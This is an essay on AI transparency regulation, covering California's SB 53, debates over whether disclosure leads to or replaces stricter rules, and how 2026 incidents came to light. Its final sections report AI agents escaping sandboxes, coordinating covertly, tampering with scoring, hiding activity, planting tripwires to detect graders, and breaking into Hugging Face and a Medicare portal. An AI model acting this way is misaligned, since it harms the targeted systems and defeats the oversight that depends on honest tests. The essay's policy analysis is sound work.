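Their guiding principle was "trust but verify". Developers understand their own technology best, so policy should draw on what they know, but others must be able to check what they claim. Published documents, independent evaluators and employees who can report problems safely all help outsiders check those claims.

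The group supported the principle with three historical cases:

- In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses long before, but the network's early design choices were hard to reverse.
- Tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful, while paying for public statements that emphasised doubt. They also lobbied against strong warnings, and the first American rule, in 1966, required only one cautious line on each packet.
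- Oil companies modelled global warming accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s but told the public that the science was uncertain. Outside assessors could have given governments the evidence sooner.

In all three cases the danger was real and someone knew about it early, so the cases cannot show how often early warnings are false. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

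The group's examples of successful regulation also support rules that go beyond disclosure. Pesticide makers need official registration, and building codes and seat belt laws set safety standards, but the 1966 tobacco label was a weak disclosure rule. These examples make a better case for acting early than for relying on transparency alone. Bommasani and colleagues also call transparency necessary but insufficient.

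To show how much developers leave out, they used an index that scored 14 developers in 2024. The developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models in use. To fill the second gap, they recommended compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They advised governments to start with a short list of clearly defined harms and revise it as reports arrive, because a very broad definition can make the important cases hard to find. They also warned that reporting systems in other fields miss many incidents even when the law requires reports.

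In July 2025 all 17 signatories of the 2024 statement published a longer argument with Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who had worked on the California report. This time several of them declared their ties to companies. They had earlier treated transparency rules mainly as a subject for study, but now recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. On this point they now largely agreed with Casper and colleagues.

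### What SB 53 requires

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and later revised it to follow the California report. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes one of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project. The sponsor cited the report's finding that evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was unclear but growing, and wanted to gather more of it by requiring disclosure. Opponents of SB 1047 had instead treated weak evidence as a reason not to legislate.

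AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, begins with the legislature's reasons for the law. Major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but some did not report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public, so the legislature wanted compulsory, standardised reports.

The law covers a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. The law places more duties on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

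Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
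- It evades the control of its developer or user.

| Duty | Who must comply | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Summarise risks from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
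| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency |

The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response and how it prevents the theft of trained parameters. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

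SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, but a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. This makes the company's promises binding, so the law is slightly more than a pure transparency mandate. It also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. An existing system card can satisfy these requirements. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

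A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, alters them or takes them without permission, and the result is death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury.
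- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. Under these definitions, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model if the theft injured nobody. The definitions follow the advice to begin with a narrow list, but they exclude many near misses, which have taught regulators a lot in aviation. Members of the public may report incidents too, but they see little of what developers report because the law exempts those reports from public records requests.

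SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law.

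Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which may reach $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. For the smallest of them, $1 million is just under 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### A review without a duty to act

The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review new evidence by January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first review was under way by spring 2026. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a public notice, invited comments on the three definitions by 1 June. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must also send the legislature and the governor anonymized yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports.

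The definitions need regular review. The California report notes that developers now need less computing power to reach a given level of performance, so a fixed compute threshold may eventually miss capable models.

But the department has to review only whom the law covers, not whether the disclosures are useful or whether the evidence calls for stricter rules. It also cannot change the definitions itself. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change them by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. SB 53 is therefore adaptive only in a limited sense. It sets what officials must examine and when, but doesn't require anyone to act on what they find. It also lacks the blueprint that the academics proposed in 2024, which would have linked particular findings to particular responses.

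### Who accepted the narrower bill

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million and made risk assessments of internal models confidential.

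Newsom is the clearest example of an SB 1047 opponent who accepted SB 53. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. His office praised the new law for building public trust while allowing innovation to continue (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he also presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

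He had objected in 2024 that SB 1047 covered models based on their cost and computing power, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. The distinction between substantive and process rules may help explain this, since a badly placed threshold does less damage when it triggers a report than when it can keep a model off the market.

Anthropic supported the bill, as did labour unions and several groups worried about catastrophe, including Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. For these groups, the bill was much weaker than SB 1047, but it made some disclosures compulsory. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all objected to SB 1047, are not on the Senate's list of supporters and opponents.

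Many business groups still opposed the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Those changes suggest that opponents were most concerned about audits, penalties and the publication of internal risk assessments.

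The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a vote of 29 to 8 on the final text in September. SB 1047 had passed the Senate by the same margin of 21 votes, so the move to disclosure did not widen the margin there. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7, a slightly wider margin than SB 1047's.

### What disclosure costs

Little evidence supports the premise that disclosure is cheap. The Senate's fiscal analysis covers only the state's costs, not developers'. It reports that the California Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants.

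Supporters argued that the bill's demands were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues expected low costs because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. The law firm Crowell & Moring, however, describes "meaningful regulatory burdens" in its briefing *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*. It also expects California to apply the law to companies based elsewhere that sell their products in the state.

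Suppose, as an invented example, that a large developer needs 20 extra staff, at $400,000 each, to comply. The $8 million cost would be 1.6 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and 0.04 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. Even if the actual figure were several times higher, the direct cost would be small for the leading companies, though it would be a greater burden on a company just above the threshold.

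A disclosure law may cost companies more in legal exposure than in paperwork. Casper and colleagues want dangerous practices to become visible to courts, so they mean disclosure to make some companies easier to sue. Bommasani and colleagues expect companies with good practices to face fewer lawsuits and those with poor practices to face more. If they are right, the cost will fall mainly on companies with poor practices, as it should. But a company that fears lawsuits may write bland assessments, which would make the evidence less useful to everyone.

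Reporting systems can also be expensive for governments. The California report cites an estimate that the federal system for mandatory cyber incident reporting would cost billions of dollars over ten years. SB 53 should produce far fewer reports because it covers a handful of developers and defines incidents narrowly, but those limits also reduce what the state can learn.

### Compelled speech

A company could challenge a disclosure law as compelled speech under the US First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not "unduly burdensome". Courts are less likely to accept a demand for highly subjective statements.

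Parts of SB 53 easily fit this description, since a model's release date and the languages it supports are plain facts. An assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge because it involves judgement on a subject that experts dispute. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer might argue that SB 53 similarly makes developers take a position on whether their products could cause a catastrophe.

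California could answer that SB 53 lets each developer describe its own methods in its own words and does not require it to agree that a catastrophe is likely. It could also cite the need to protect public safety. Requirements to disclose plain facts are the most likely to survive a court challenge, but the two camps mostly disagree about matters of judgement. If lawmakers limited the law to undisputed facts, it would be easier to defend but would provide less information about the danger.

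### Which risks a developer must report

Casper and colleagues describe their 15 objectives as "risk-agnostic", meaning that they do not assume any particular danger. SB 53 is not risk-agnostic, because it directs companies' attention to weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, the harms that pessimists fear most. It does not require developers to report on discrimination, lost jobs or ordinary fraud, however common they become.

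Optimists such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who most want information about AI in use, can object that SB 53 requires developers to disclose a model's intended uses but not figures on its actual use. The California report had found developers least open about the effects of their models in use. If the danger of catastrophe is small, the law could produce years of reports on risks that never materialise and little information about the problems that occur.

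The thresholds, however, reflect optimists' concerns. The law does not cover risks from information that people could easily find without AI, an exclusion that resembles the marginal-risk test Martin Casado and other sceptics had demanded. Most incidents count only if someone has died or been injured, and developers decide which capabilities are dangerous. A pessimist could therefore object that an empty incident register would prove little, because a model could come close to causing a disaster without triggering a report.

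## 2026: whether disclosure leads to stricter rules or takes their place

SB 53 makes developers disclose risks, but it doesn't require anyone to act on them. A supporter could treat it as the first of several laws or as a reason not to pass any more. On 20 April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI published *Radical Optionality*, the fullest recent defence of requiring disclosure first and deciding on stricter rules later.

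### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to build the capacity to regulate AI now, and to hold back restrictions until it becomes clear that they are needed. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years. They mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
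- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will create or how best to govern them.
- Because the systems would have military uses, some government oversight is inevitable.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

A preview of *Radical Optionality* also assumed that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks, an assumption many pessimists would reject. The published essay drops it, but Winter and Bullock still rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

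The plan is radical mainly because Winter and Bullock would let governments spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on preparation. They argue that, given the stakes, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would be worth taking. The only burden they want to keep low is the burden on innovation.

Much of the money would go to information and staff. Developers would publish what they can without harming their business and send more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule from the Biden years would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also propose hiring more experts, paying for government testing of models, protecting whistleblowers and setting voluntary standards for guarding trained parameters against theft.

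They want agencies to be able to update the definition of a frontier model. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with a $100 million threshold. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

The case for radical optionality over the status quo is based on how the plan would work out under different forecasts. If AI progress stalls, taxpayers will have paid for unneeded preparations, but developers will have lost little. If AI becomes dangerous quickly, officials will have the staff and information to respond. If public alarm forces the government to regulate, companies should prefer competent, targeted rules to hasty ones. In a July article, Bullock (2026) concluded that radical optionality beats the status quo under most worldviews.

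Bullock concedes that the proposal will not satisfy everyone. People who are confident that strict regulation would do more good than harm will find it too weak, though he thinks they should still prefer it to doing nothing. Libertarians may object that it gives the government a new power and trusts officials not to invent reasons to use it. Bullock also doesn't try to persuade people who are certain that such advanced AI won't arrive in their lifetimes.

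### How disclosure could lead to stricter rules

The libertarian objection is a fear of escalation, in which a disclosure law causes later restrictions that would not otherwise have passed. It could happen in four steps:

1. A law requires developers to report on dangers and pays officials to read the reports.
2. The reports describe what might go wrong but not what people would lose without the models, so officials mostly learn about risks.
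3. Officials or campaigners use the reports to argue for stricter rules. These are now easier to introduce, because an office exists to enforce them and companies already employ people to comply.
4. The stricter rules cover more companies and produce more reports, which become arguments for the next extension.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written while the bill was before the legislature, predicts this kind of growth. It calls the risks small and the bill's costs greater than its benefits for companies of every size. SB 53 does not cover large companies that customise another developer's model, but the article predicts that California will regulate them if the practice becomes common. It also advises developers whose revenue is too low for the bill's main duties to plan for the exemption to "narrow or vanish". The legislature's findings support this prediction, since they mention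 that smaller developers may one day need additional legislation.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, believes people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses, according to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. A law about catastrophes that have not happened fails that test even if it only requires reports.

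Sceptics also worry about how far a state law can spread. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that California's rules often become the national standard. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a Michigan bill that has no computing threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Reason, which also favours free markets, is more willing to accept SB 53 itself. It thinks the law could serve as a common model for the states, and would judge it by the value of the information it produces.

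In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Albergotti (2025) reported that AI companies opposed SB 53 because they saw it as a first step toward further regulation, and that the White House saw the bill as another reason to block state AI laws.

Optimists who want disclosure and nothing more have some reason for this fear, because some of their allies see disclosure as a first step. Winter and Bullock describe independent audits as what should follow once transparency and reporting rules are in place. The policy writer Anton Leicht, who opposes a pause in AI development, proposes a similar sequence of transparency, then audits, then targeted measures against any remaining risks.

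Winter and Bullock reply that depriving regulators of information and staff is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation, because a government that learns of a danger late may respond more harshly and less competently than one that has followed the technology for years. They rely on elected politicians to restrain overzealous agencies. They also point out that their measures mostly help officials learn, and that they deliberately left out wider emergency powers. In their view, the US Department of War was already abusing such powers in 2026 to punish Anthropic for positions it took in a contract negotiation.

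This addresses fears about officials better than fears about politicians, since a legislature that overreacts to a report is unlikely to restrain an agency that does the same. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls transparency and government capacity necessary but warns that capacity "can be used for bad ends". Its main concern is a government that can closely monitor and control how people use a technology they depend on. SB 53 gives California far less power than that, because the state receives reports from developers but no records of what individual users do.

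### How disclosure could take the place of stricter rules

Many pessimists fear the reverse, which is substitution. A disclosure law would then prevent stricter rules that would otherwise have passed:

1. The public demands that legislators do something about AI.
2. Legislators choose disclosure because it costs the state little and companies resist it less than other rules.
3. They tell voters that they have acted, and public pressure falls.
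4. Companies point to the law when anyone proposes another one.
5. A developer then discloses a serious danger, and no official has the duty or the power to respond.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), their book on why disclosure laws fail, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider offer an explanation of the second step. Disclosure appeals to legislators who trust markets because it promises better-informed customers, and to those who value personal autonomy because it leaves people to choose for themselves. It needs little public money, since companies bear most of the cost. It also lets legislators respond to a scandal without the fight that a stricter rule would provoke. When a disclosure law fails, legislators tend to conclude that people need more or better disclosure, and so put off asking whether the problem needs a different remedy.

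Their evidence of failure comes mostly from documents meant to help ordinary people with unfamiliar decisions, such as loan terms and medical consent forms. Few people read these documents, and fewer understand them. This evidence applies poorly to frontier AI, where the main readers are researchers, journalists and officials who study such material for a living. Their account of legislators' motives applies better, although the move from SB 1047 to SB 53 won over California's governor without gaining any votes in the state Senate.

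In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency. But it points out that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. A company could also publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about such risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments.

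The group worries most about Congress copying SB 53. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend it fairly easily, whereas Congress may take years to change even a law that almost everyone agrees is out of date. A weak federal law could therefore last much longer than a weak state one, particularly if it also displaced stricter state laws.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) also concludes that SB 53 is not enough. It compares the law with nuclear regulation, which requires safety committees and quality assurance programmes to help prevent accidents. But a California Assembly analysis of the bill had presented transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". Legislators who accept that description have little reason to look for other ways to ensure them.

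Sceptics of regulation also share this concern. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), an interview published by the American Enterprise Institute, Bronwyn Howell called the rush to regulate AI a "safety valve for the politicians" whom the public expects to act. She compared it to the old requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of each motor car. Pedestrians learned to watch for the man instead of the car, and were unprepared when he was gone. Howell concluded that governments should regulate less in advance, while most pessimists conclude the opposite.

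*contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply to Leicht, asks what should happen after transparency and audits reveal that a system is too dangerous. Its author is already convinced that only a global pause would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and argues that three years have been spent on "weak-sauce" requests. Evidence that could inform a later decision has little value to someone who believes they already know what it will show.

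New York's RAISE Act is some evidence for this fear. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the version the legislature passed in 2025 because it would have stopped developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, and Winter and Bullock describe the result as mostly transparency requirements. California's law may have made it easier for New York to accept a weaker bill, but lobbying and a wish for uniform state rules could also explain the change.

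Weak laws can also have a more practical cause, a lack of capacity. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which draws on interviews about AI policy in North Carolina, considers why measures to make AI visible took effect first. It acknowledges that state AI policy could be read as largely symbolic. But its interviewees repeatedly mentioned a lack of capacity, and one said that the people who had to carry out the commitments were overwhelmed. If capacity is the main obstacle, paying for more staff may do more to bring about strict regulation than rejecting mild laws would.

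Winter and Bullock urge people who want stricter rules to support their measures and keep campaigning for more. They consider sweeping restrictions, such as an international ban on frontier AI development, politically impossible in the near future. Their advice assumes that a mild policy doesn't weaken support for a strong one. Psychologists and economists have tested that assumption on climate policy.

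### The carbon tax experiments

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments on whether a "nudge" reduces support for a carbon tax. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. The one they tested would have signed households up for renewable electricity unless they chose another plan. Their paper, *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, cites the economist Richard Thaler's earlier observation that there was little evidence for such an effect.

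In the first experiment, 201 people made a hypothetical decision about a carbon tax of $40 per ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70 percent when it was the only option and 55 percent when the nudge was also available. Because people offered the nudge could choose both, a forced choice between the two cannot explain the difference.

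Later experiments changed how the researchers described the tax, which nudge they offered and which policy people considered first.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone or considered first | Support with the nudge available or considered first |
|---|---:|---:|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeated with more people | 72% | 63% |
| Repeated with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, second test | 45% | 26% |
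| Costs stressed, nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Order varied, general public | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| Order varied, final experiment | 70% | 60% |

The pension nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, which suggests that people were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. A mild measure reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem. Experience did little to prevent this, since the effect appeared among policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. Three of the smaller differences in the table could each be due to chance, but the effect was clear when the researchers combined the environmental experiments.

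Participants rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, or more so, although the tax would cut emissions much further. In the final experiment, the researchers told one group that the nudge would have only a small effect. Support for the tax in that group was 72 percent, about the same as when people considered the tax first, and support for the nudge barely changed. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes had a similar effect.

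For AI, the experiments best support the third step of the substitution mechanism, in which a mild law relieves the pressure to do more. But participants decided within minutes, with no lobbying and no real consequences. A carbon tax also raises their own bills, so they have a reason to welcome an easy alternative. A rule for a few AI companies would cost most voters much less directly. And the nudge gave people no new information about the climate, while an AI disclosure might reveal a danger that increases support for strict rules. The results are therefore a better guide to a legislature that debates both policies together than to what voters will want five years after a disclosure law passes.

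Legislators could also state the limits of disclosure in the law itself, for example that publishing a safety framework does not prove a model is safe. The experiments suggest that this would protect support for stricter rules without losing the disclosure law many votes.

### What followed the Toxics Release Inventory

American pollution law is one case in which strict rules followed disclosure. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that made factories report each year how much they released of some 300 chemicals, but set no limit on the releases. The EPA published the reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

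The first figures, published in 1989, showed that factories were releasing more than two billion pounds of these chemicals into the air each year. Supporters of stricter pollution law used the figures in Congress. Over the previous two decades, the EPA had set standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants. In 1990 Congress named 189 and told the agency to base limits on what the cleanest plants already achieved. The EPA also expanded the reporting requirements during the 1990s, nearly doubling the list of chemicals and adding industries such as mining and electric power.

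This resembles the escalation that optimists fear, but the inventory was only one cause of it. Congress had debated strengthening the Clean Air Act throughout the 1980s and might have acted anyway. The reporting duties also did not grow steadily. In 2006 the EPA allowed more plants to file shorter reports, and Congress reversed that change in 2009.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some companies promised cuts soon after they saw their totals, before any new limit applied to them. Other pollution rules were taking effect at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to publicity. Many companies estimated their releases instead of measuring them, and a plant that fell below the reporting threshold could disappear from the figures while still polluting.

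The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. Factories reported in pounds, so a newspaper could rank them and residents could see what the plant nearby released. Under SB 53, each developer describes its methods in its own words, and the public cannot read individual incident reports. Congress could also assign the new air pollution rules to an agency that had regulated air pollution for 20 years. No American agency has comparable experience or powers over frontier AI. The inventory suggests that disclosure leads to limits most easily when it produces comparable numbers and a regulator is ready to use them.

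### When both sides can support the same law

An optimist and a pessimist may both support a disclosure law because they expect different political effects. The law could lead to stricter rules, take their place, or make no difference to later rules. Suppose the optimist thinks strict rules are harmful and would lose as much from the first outcome as they would gain from the second, while the reverse is true for the pessimist. If the disclosed information had no value in itself, the optimist should support the law only if they thought it more likely to replace stricter rules than to lead to them, and the pessimist only if they thought the opposite. They would not both have reason to support it if they made the same political forecast.

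In an invented example, an optimist puts the chance of escalation at 15 percent and of substitution at 30 percent, while a pessimist puts them at 35 and 20 percent. Each sees a political advantage of 15 points and supports the law. If the state then extends the law in its second year, the optimist may come to accept the pessimist's forecast. The optimist would then see a 15-point disadvantage and should want to repeal the law. Years of alarming reports with no response could likewise end the pessimist's support.

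The optimist and the pessimist can each accept some political disadvantage in exchange for the information. If the information is worth a tenth as much to each of them as getting their way on strict rules, each can accept a disadvantage of up to 10 points. The optimist in the example would still leave the agreement after the extension, but a smaller change in forecast would not break it.

An optimist who expects reassuring test results will also expect demand for strict rules to fade, while a pessimist who expects alarming results will expect it to grow. Both forecasts can be reasonable before the results arrive, but afterward it becomes harder to hold both. The agreement on disclosure could still last if both sides had accepted in advance that some results should lead to strict rules and others should not.

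### Who decides, and on what evidence

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day be insufficient, and they think restrictions could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks to public safety are appearing. They don't set a test for either condition, and a pessimist is likely to think both have been met well before an optimist does. One reader of Bullock's article praised it for separating the decision to build capacity from the decision to use it, but called the second decision harder.

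One of their suggestions is an "if-then" rule, which takes effect only when a specified condition is met. Legislators would have to specify what to measure, what result counts, who confirms it and what the developer must then do. For instance, a rule might require a developer to suspend a model if two independent laboratories find that it can evade shutdown. Like the blueprint that academics proposed in 2024, such a rule would settle the response before the evidence arrived, and optimists would know that no weaker finding would trigger the suspension. But the rule would not cover dangers that legislators had failed to foresee.

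Legislators may act too slowly if they keep the decision for themselves. By Winter and Bullock's count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. An agency could act faster, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal experts to have the legal authority to respond to an imminent catastrophe. Some proposals from later in 2026 would provide that authority, but the Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can delegate to agencies.

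Agencies may also be less independent than the plan requires. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed to *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Such an agency could ignore a serious warning because the president favours rapid development, or use a minor one to punish a company the president dislikes. Bullock writes that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to require regulation. Unless the law defines a trigger for regulation, that judgement will fall to whoever holds office when an alarming report arrives.

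## 2026: how each camp read the incidents and test results

Before 2026, optimists and pessimists argued mainly about evidence they expected to see, and much of it became public that year. AI models did very well on tests that earlier models had failed, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. Both camps had wanted disclosure laws partly to get such evidence, but most of it was revealed in other ways.

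### Benchmarks

The signatories of the 2025 joint statement, which Asterisk published, thought AI might master even the third version of ARC-AGI by 2027 or 2028. People can solve every environment in that version, but the best model scored about 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent the same day when the software around it used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model works from. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and it did not claim that Astra was a general intelligence.

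A law requiring developers to publish scores would therefore also have to require them to describe the test conditions, and it would need some check on the tests themselves. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems, belongs to a family of tests on the signatories' list. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the set's problems that models often failed. At least 59 percent of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The faulty problems make up about a sixth of the whole set.

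ARC-AGI scores rose faster than they needed to for the signatories' dates to hold, but this did little to settle the argument, because both camps had thought such results possible. Disclosure laws had little to do with the scores being published, since SB 53 does not require disclosure of general test scores.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It ran hundreds of them in sandboxes (closed test environments) and expected each to work alone. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents found a way to communicate and divided the work between them. Some tried to interfere with the scoring or hide what they were doing. They also gained access to the internet, and many went to Hugging Face,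 a company that hosts AI models and tools, to look for information that would help them.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and in August it published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation on 26 August. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and files, about 700 of which joined the attack. Their main explanation was that the agents were trying to learn how the test scored them.

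War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* reports that some of the agents declined to take part in what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking". Others planted hidden tripwires to observe a suspected grader, even though this could end their own run, and shared what they learned with the other agents. No one appears to have specified that tactic in advance.

The victim told the public about the attack before the developer had traced it to its own agents. Outside investigators provided much of the detail about how the agents behaved.

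### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident took much longer to become public. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal test. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

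OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

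Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after speaking to Sam Altman by phone. He said OpenAI took "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts".

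The Australian public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. Fourteen of those days passed after OpenAI sent its email, so the government was responsible for some of the delay. But Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion, and it might have remained unknown if OpenAI had not searched its records.

### What disclosure laws contributed

Smaller incidents also became public in irregular ways. Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The case became known in early September, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months. In another case, agents invented human identities during a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the institute, a government body, published its own report.

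In October, agents tested by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, points out that no regulator had required either to publish.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who made it public |
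|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 16 July | The victim |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 24 September | The Australian prime minister |
| Attempts on Epoch AI's website | October | 13 November | The tester and its target, voluntarily |

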